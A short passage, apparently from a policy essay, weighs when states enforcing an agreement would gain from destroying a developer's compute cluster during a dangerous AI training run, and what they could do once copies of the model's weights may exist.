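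Supporters can answer that chips still matter after training. Someone with only a few servers could run a large model, but could not serve millions of users or run huge numbers of copies for research. Destroying the cluster would also prevent its next training run. This answer is weaker for a model that is dangerous even as a single copy, such as one that could help design a biological weapon.

Force is therefore most useful before or early in a run, when members know least about the model. Later they may have better evidence, but the developer will have had more time to copy the model. Once members believe that copies exist, they would do better to negotiate for the weights, monitor other clusters large enough to continue the training, and prepare defenses against what the model can do.
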